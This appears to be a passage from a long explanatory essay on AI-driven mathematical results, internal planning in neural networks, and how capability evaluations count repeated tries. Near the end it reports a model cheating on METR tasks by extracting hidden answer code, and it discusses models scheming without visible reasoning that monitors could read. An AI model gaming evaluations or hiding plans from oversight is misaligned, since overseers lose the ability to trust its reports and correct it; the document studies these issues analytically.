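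That is most of a counterexample, but a pair has five coefficients and a cubic has four, whereas the map has to go from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. Tao imposes extra equations to cut the space of pairs and the space of cubics down to three dimensions each. The remaining pairs form a curved set inside a five-dimensional space, and there is no obvious reason why polynomial formulas should be able to flatten it into ordinary space. For one choice of equations they can, and the result is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable. Tao called this a miracle and had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* later gave an explanation that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates.

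Others quickly extended the result. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that A. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's post, and that D. Speyer explained them three days later using the tangent lines of a curve. Gao then built new counterexamples in higher dimensions, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs. de Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, used the result to construct counterexamples to a related conjecture.

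### How did the model find it?

The public record does not show how Fable found its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In late July, the mathematician Melissa Lee noted in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that nobody had published the prompts or the model's output. Lee thought the difficulty had been to find a good way through an enormous space of possible maps. That is a sensible guess, but she inferred it from the answer. Fable may have tried millions of maps with a computer algebra program, or it may have thought of multiplying polynomials and worked forwards from there.

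Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, was one of two people who tried to reconstruct a route to the counterexample. In September he still found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at it. In van den Essen (2026), *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he looks for one by hand. He starts from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z, which has x as a factor. No polynomial in a reversible map can be factored this way, so any map that contains it and has a constant determinant is a counterexample. He then makes the simplest choice at every step until only six unknown numbers are left, solves for them, and gets Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

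This shows that the right sequence of simple choices leads to the map with very little trial and error. But van den Essen already knew that the map existed, and a former student had told him that one of its three polynomials was a product. Van den Essen himself at first thought that extending this kind of polynomial into a counterexample was too much to hope for. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had many equally simple choices to try, and no reason to persist with these.

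The other attempt used Fable itself. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit showed one copy of the model the counterexample and had it write hints for a second copy that hadn't seen it. The first copy added hints when the second failed and removed some when it succeeded. The hints that worked included looking for a map that sends three points to the same point and avoiding the standard simplified forms that specialists use. SonOfLilit doubted that a short summary of these ideas would be enough for Fable to succeed consistently. Fable can therefore find the counterexample with hints based on the answer, but we learn little from this about how it found the counterexample the first time.

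Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the transcript, or by giving fresh copies of the model the original prompt and counting how many find a counterexample. Because Fable's training data predates the announcement, that experiment would also give an estimate of p, the chance of success on one try.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

OpenAI has said much more about its Navier–Stokes run. The prize problem is whether the equations allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official statement allows four kinds of answer, of which A and B would prove that flows stay smooth and C and D would refute it. Separate groups of agents worked on proof and refutation, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance.

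The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. At first its agents worked on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a better-trained version of the model during the run.

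The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote 130 billion tokens in the 88 hours before they had a proof. That is about 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents in the group that succeeded. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at public rates for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated several million dollars.

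These numbers are small compared with the space of possible proofs, so the run was not a brute-force search. If a serious attempt took 100,000 tokens, the run would amount to 1.3 million attempts, and choosing the best of them would supply about 20 bits of information. The rest of the information needed for the proof had to come from the model, the people directing it, or earlier mathematics.

Much of the solution came from earlier mathematics. Mathematicians can easily write down a flow that breaks down and then calculate the outside force needed to produce it, but that force is usually rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. They stack infinitely many layers of flow that are each harmless alone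 but break down together. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was still too rough. OpenAI's agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet, found a way to keep it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

People chose the problem, invented the strategy and redirected the agents when one line of work looked promising, which is a fair reason to doubt that the search showed general reasoning. But the strategy's own inventors had failed to complete the remaining step, and the agents completed it in under four days. OpenAI's account mentions no human contribution to the mathematics during the run except the choice of what to pass on.

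The agents may also have had help that OpenAI didn't intend. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same family of problems, partly with OpenAI's models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that Bubeck denied this, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the two mathematicians'. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. If so, some of the agents' guidance came from the pair without their agreement.

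### One prompt per problem

In its next large release, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI's researchers therefore could not have redirected the work on most of these problems halfway through, the way they did with Navier–Stokes.

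The model can try and abandon many ideas before it answers a single prompt. The hit rate was also about 9%, so one could describe the whole exercise as a search over problems in which OpenAI kept the ones that worked. Given that rate, the best guess for a particular open problem is that the model would make no reported progress. The rate matters less for whether the successes involved reasoning, because a mathematician who made progress on one in eleven open problems chosen by somebody else would be exceptionally productive.

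About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mathematicians have to check the papers without such code by reading the proofs, which is a large task with 722 manuscripts.

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, this time with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division takes too long for large networks, but a fast method guarantees at least about 88% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best division. In *The Mathocalypse*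 (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Moshkovitz's remark counts against the idea that these systems only rearrange known tricks, which is part of what Tao meant by "artificial general cleverness". But it describes the proof rather than how the system found it, and a new construction could still have come from a very long search with many failures. The same is true of people, since few mathematicians publish the constructions that failed. Anyone who says the system merely searched would have to explain how it came to propose something that specialists had not thought of. Trying many things explains this only if the search was fairly likely to find it.

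### Breaking records without answering the question

The competition to find elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution. Repeating this step produces new solutions forever. The rank is roughly the number of unrelated starting solutions needed to generate all the others, which is 1 for this curve.

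Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The record had risen by only one in the previous two decades. But Quanta Magazine's report, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), presents the race as evidence of those limits. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

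The difference between AI's results on the Jacobian conjecture and on curves of high rank lies partly in the questions, so it doesn't show that AI was reasoning about the first and only searching on the second. One map was enough to refute the conjecture. A curve of rank 32 is just as easy to appreciate, but neither it nor a curve of rank 100 could show that there is no highest rank. Settling that requires an argument about all curves at once, which a search for individual curves won't produce.

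The race is therefore good evidence that a search can be productive without new ideas, but weaker evidence of what AI can't do. A fairer test would be to give a system like OpenAI's the question of whether ranks have a limit. Even if it failed, the question would only be one of many that nobody has solved.

### Did the systems grasp why?

It is possible to find a counterexample without knowing why it works. Fable could have produced the same map by noticing how cubic polynomials split into factors, or by solving a set of equations that happened to have a solution. Jiang's use of AI shows that a model could help find the reason once the example existed, but not that Fable knew the reason beforehand.

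The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of general reasoning. There are infinitely many possible flows, so no list of cases can settle the problem, and the answer has to be an argument. In OpenAI's description, the central part of the fluid spirals inwards and stretches, while enormous terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. It is very unlikely that the agents produced this cancellation without any grasp of which terms have to balance. It is less clear whether any single agent understood the whole argument, since thousands of them contributed pieces.

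The agents' move from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes may be only weak evidence of understanding. Bubeck said that their Euler solution used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while their Navier–Stokes proof resembled the pair's method. The Euler result may therefore have helped OpenAI's staff choose the next problem more than it helped the agents solve it.

Buzzard told Roytburg that someone who really understands a result can reconstruct it from the central idea alone. This suggests a direct test. One could give a model a one-paragraph summary of its own proof, in a fresh session without access to the original, and ask it to rebuild the proof and then prove a version with one assumption changed. A system that had found a cancellation by chance would probably need another enormous run, while one that understood why the terms cancel should need only a small fraction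 of the effort.

### What people can learn

Blumberg's main objection was that people want to learn something from the answer. He imagined Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured", and asked whether anyone would care. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the Jacobian conjecture in a 1998 list of major problems, and Blumberg said Smale expected a solution to teach us more about how nature is structured.

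In their September declaration, 25 Fields medallists make a similar complaint about the general use of major open problems as AI benchmarks. They see solving such problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well when people did the solving, because they usually had to understand a famous problem better before they could solve it. An AI company can now collect solutions without trying to understand the mathematics, and others may not either. The signatories think this harms mathematics.

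Within four days, people had an infinite family of counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and more than one explanation of why they exist. By Buzzard's standard, van den Essen understands the map, because he can rebuild it from a single polynomial. This understanding depended on the counterexample being small enough to study and on people wanting to study it, often with AI's help, not on whether Fable understood it.

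Long proofs are harder to learn from. A language model wrote the first proof of the Euler result that Alpöge sent to Buckmaster, who described it as "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two had planned to spend more time on an elegant version, but they published early after OpenAI heard of their progress. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, calling it "AI slop". Competition to be first had cut short the work of making the proof intelligible, which is the kind of harm the medallists had in mind.

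The extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to 听雨 (2026), in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁*, Alpöge used Claude to prove it in November, in 17.37 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without stopping would take 201 days. Much of that code presumably spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, so a readable version could be far shorter. Until somebody writes one, mathematicians can be certain that the hypothesis is true without being able to explain why.

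## Whether networks plan internally or rely on learned intuition

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 tried a million polynomials or went straight to the right one. Even counting the tries can't fully separate searching from recognising the answer, because a network may run through alternatives internally before it produces any output. To look for this internal search, researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and check them for signs of moves or words it has not yet produced. They can then alter those numbers and see whether the output changes. Much of this work concerns games, where it is fairly clear what a plan would look like.

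### Chess with and without search

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it could search up to 200 million possibilities per second, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its designers had also built in chess knowledge in the form of patterns that its chips could recognise and score. Twenty years later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described DeepMind's AlphaZero, which needed far less search. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish, a champion program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero did not lose any of their 100 games, because its neural network was good at judging which moves were worth examining. At a minute per move, it still examined about 5 million positions, vastly more than the grandmasters Newell and Simon described.

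In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning a chess game after any given move. Their program doesn't search during play. It makes one estimate for each legal move, usually about 30, and picks the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

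They also held a tournament between programs with and without search. The ratings below use a different scale from ratings for games against people. A lead of 400 rating points means winning about 91% of the available game points.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | none |
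| Stockfish, the network's teacher | none | 2,711 |

Search still adds a lot of playing strength, but a better network can nearly make up for its absence. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was almost as strong without search as AlphaZero was with it.

A network that judges each position afresh can fail to finish a won game. When several moves led to a near-certain win, Ruoss and colleagues' network rated them about equally, so it could start on one checkmate, then switch to another, without completing either. For the online games, the researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

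### How training absorbs search

The network could play without search because Stockfish had already done the searching. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of the 15.3 billion estimates used for training, or about 24 years of computing time in total. The network did more than store these estimates. It solved 95% of the test puzzles, though fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

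AlphaZero had no teacher except its own search. In each position, its network gives every move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search then follows many lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have gone well so far or that it has rarely tried. Training adjusts the network to agree with what the search found. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, it reduces

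(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here v is the predicted result and z the actual one, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. Suppose a position has only two moves, a quiet one and a sacrifice. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins and spends 80% of its visits on it. The second part of the formula is then 2.4, and it would fall to 0.5 if the network also gave the sacrifice 80%. After training on many such positions, the network favours similar sacrifices before any search begins, so the next search starts from better guesses.

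*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this cycle expert iteration, with search as the slow expert and the network as its fast apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the two complement each other because a search finds a strong move in one position but learns nothing that applies to others, while a network can generalise. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers has a similar effect.

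If a system needs a thousand tries to solve a problem, training it on the successful ones could make it usually succeed on the first. This matters for the danger of AI systems as well as for chess.

The finished network is hard to classify. If it plays the sacrifice immediately, it may have learned that positions with a certain look usually favour the sacrifice, or it may have learned to work through the sacrifice, the capture and the checkmate internally. Either method would reduce the training error and produce the same move.

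### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off Leela's external search and tried to determine whether its network plans internally or relies on learned intuition. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information is stored on which square.

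The researchers kept 22,500 of 900,000 chess puzzles, choosing those that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

To test cause and effect, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this spoils the answer, the square held information that the network was using. Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent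 to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among squares that were not part of the first or third move and had not been changed, even the most influential would have cut the probability only to 37%.

They also traced how the information travels. One component often carries it from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Switching off that connection sets one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Switching off the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

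Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

Leela's network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult tactical positions. But the experiments followed only one line of play, and a search would compare several. Jenner and colleagues also weren't certain why the opponent's reply mattered so little, though they suggest that it is usually obvious. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How it does so depends heavily on the position.

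A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last. Leela's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and the late layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the activations away from caution, Leela solved 72% of the puzzles.

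Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search that Leela's developers use in training, and it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average, so the training target was not to blame. More likely, caution pays off in most games, and the network applied it in positions where it doesn't. Planning and habit thus compete within a single network, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the network failed to find the right one. An evaluator who saw only Leela's moves would have concluded that it had missed thousands of winning moves that its middle layers had found.

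### Planning without a search to copy

Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found planning in a network that had no search to imitate. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without any built-in model of what its moves would do.

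The researchers trained probes to read two predictions for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait five moves before starting, the plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to search.

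For the causal test, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

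| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4% to 32% |

The plans therefore influence what the network does. Because the network also seems to compare routes, it comes closer than Leela to the mesa-optimisers, or internal searchers, that worried Hubinger and colleagues. But the evidence that it evaluates routes comes mostly from individual examples. Sokoban is also an unusually convenient case, because the network's layers have the same layout as the grid, so the researchers could guess where a plan would be and what form it would take. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

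### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model has no game board, so it is harder to know where to look for a plan. Rhyming verse helps, because a writer who needs a line to rhyme has a reason to choose its last word early.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they used a second network that imitates parts of the model and breaks its activity into features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

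They then suppressed those two words and strengthened "green" instead. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Tests on openly available models have given mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planned rhymes in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could also read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. The others relied on the word at the end of the first line.

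In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) replaced all the activations in every layer at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks this limits where the original finding applies but does not refute it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. If a model only ever printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but nobody would say that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to argue for a stricter definition. Under their definition, a model plans a word only if its internal representation of that word causes it to write the word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

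One test of internal planning used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold often corrected the mistakes, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. So these models can plan for the word after next.

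Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Strengthening the features for a new rhyme made the larger models use that rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning, then look back for the rhyme near the end.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models acquire planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. This counts against the claim that language models never plan, but planning of this kind is much narrower than a general ability to plan.

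### Many small rules

Some abilities that look systematic may involve no general method. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and others (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. To add 47 and 38, for example, a network might combine a rule that puts the answer in the eighties with one that makes the last digit 5, and get 85 without carrying the one. Rules like these may work on familiar sums but fail on much longer numbers.

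A network can use both step-by-step reasoning and a learned shortcut to reach the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached "Austin" partly by first identifying Texas and partly through a shortcut that skipped that step. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step affected its answer.

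A network can have an internal model of a situation without planning. Jenner and colleagues mention networks that were trained on sequences of chess or Othello moves and learned to track the board. Such a network has an internal model of the current position, but it could choose its next move by rule of thumb.

These findings may understate how much the leading models plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models have at most 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during that training, it still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, and today's leading models get a lot of that training.

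### Plans that nobody can read

When a system searches in writing, people can follow what it does, as they could with GPT-6 Astra's notes and route-finding programs on ARC-AGI-3. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but monitors can still check it. Once training has built the search into the network, there may be no drafts or rejected plans to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three purposes of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Visible reasoning helps with all three, but the institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

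One fear is that a model could scheme, or work towards secret goals, without writing anything that would alert a monitor. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models, but larger models planned better. Probes could in principle reveal some of what a model doesn't write, as they did in Sokoban, where researchers could watch a route form before the player moved. But those researchers knew the rules of the game and what a route looks like. Someone checking a language model for a hidden plan may not know what the plan is about, which makes it much harder to train a probe to find it.

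## How tests for dangerous capabilities count search

Evaluators can measure what a model accomplishes even when they can't tell how it plans. Before a release, developers and outside testers give the model tasks such as breaking into a mock company network and record how often it succeeds. If it usually fails, their conclusion depends heavily on how many tries they allow.

Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 0.2% of runs, and each run costs $20. An evaluator who spends $400 on 20 runs has a 4% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who spends $20,000 on 1,000 runs has an 86% chance. So the evaluator will probably report that the model can't do a task that the attacker will probably use it to complete.

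Twenty failures in a row can't rule out a success rate as high as 14%. For one model on one task, ruling out a rate of 0.2% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 failed runs and cost about $30,000.

But the 86% figure holds only if the attacker can recognise a success and the failures do no harm. Both conditions are realistic for someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, but neither is realistic for someone who has to get past a guard.

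### What the evaluator has to decide

Some tests report how often a single run succeeds, and others report whether any run succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports both. On a set of long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of shorter challenges, it solved 20 of 22 at least once. The second result shows which challenges the model can solve, but not how many tries an attacker would need.

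A compromise is to require more than one success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within reach if a model solves it in at least two of five runs, to rule out lucky one-offs. This rule is better for comparing two models than for judging danger, because it usually excludes tasks that a model solves only rarely. A model that succeeds in half its runs will pass the test 81% of the time. If it succeeds in 5% of runs, it will pass only 2% of the time, although an attacker with a hundred tries would almost certainly succeed.

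Evaluators also have to decide when to stop each run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked with Irregular to test this on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from having many tasks and repeating each one. (AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise enough.)

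Results also depend on the harness. A model can't use 50 million tokens if it loses most of them, so AISI had the models summarise their earlier work as they went. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used only simple methods like this one, which work for any task, and regard their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The choice of what checks the answers is easier to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, resubmitting added 25 points to the score with this feedback and 9 points without it. The feedback came from the exam's answer key, and a user who already had the correct answers would have no need to ask the model.

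Even the 9-point figure is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On a set of medical conversations, the models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Hacking is different because the target's response often shows whether an attack worked. An attacker who gets into a server knows it without an answer key, so telling a model whether its attack worked gives it little information that a real attacker would lack. The unrealistic part of these tests is usually that a failed attack has no consequences.

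### Mock networks for hacking

AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without human help. In The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest range, simulates a company network with stronger security.

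| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

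The figures for the later version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Each version had ten runs, so chance alone could easily explain why the later one did better on The Last Ones. Counting steps gives more information than counting full successes. Opus 4.6 never finished, so a count of successes would score it the same as a model that couldn't take the first step, but AISI found that it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the early Mythos Preview.

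AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network, unlike earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in for the models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

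Repeated sampling can't explain a score of 12 out of 12. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. Each run may still have contained a lot of search, since a model can try and abandon many attacks in 15 hours. But an attacker would need only one run, so the number of failed attempts within it hardly matters for judging this danger.

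The test conditions matter more. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test had no active defenders. AISI says its ranges have had no penalties for setting off alerts, and a 15-hour attack gives defenders a lot of time to notice one.

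### METR's time horizons

The non-profit METR uses a measure that makes very different tasks comparable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results on many tasks. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

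chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

The horizon is an average over tasks, so we can't tell from it how much an attacker could do with many tries. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each 32-hour task, ten tries at each with a good checker would solve 89% of them, but if it always solves the same fifth of the tasks, ten tries would still solve only 20%.

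METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that can't be checked automatically. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

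These horizons are very uncertain, partly because METR has few very long tasks. In March, METR's Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Three months later, METR faced a worse problem. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

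| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Which one comes closest depends on the danger being tested for. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do a week of software engineering, but it has shown some ability to get at information that people meant to hide, which is relevant to a test of hacking ability.

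Tests like METR's may also overstate what models can do in messier surroundings. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data on the work that models do inside AI companies. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on extrapolations of METR's results, which may account for some of the gap. The gap is still a good reason not to assume that a model that can complete a week-long test task could do any week of someone's job.

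### Plotting success against cost

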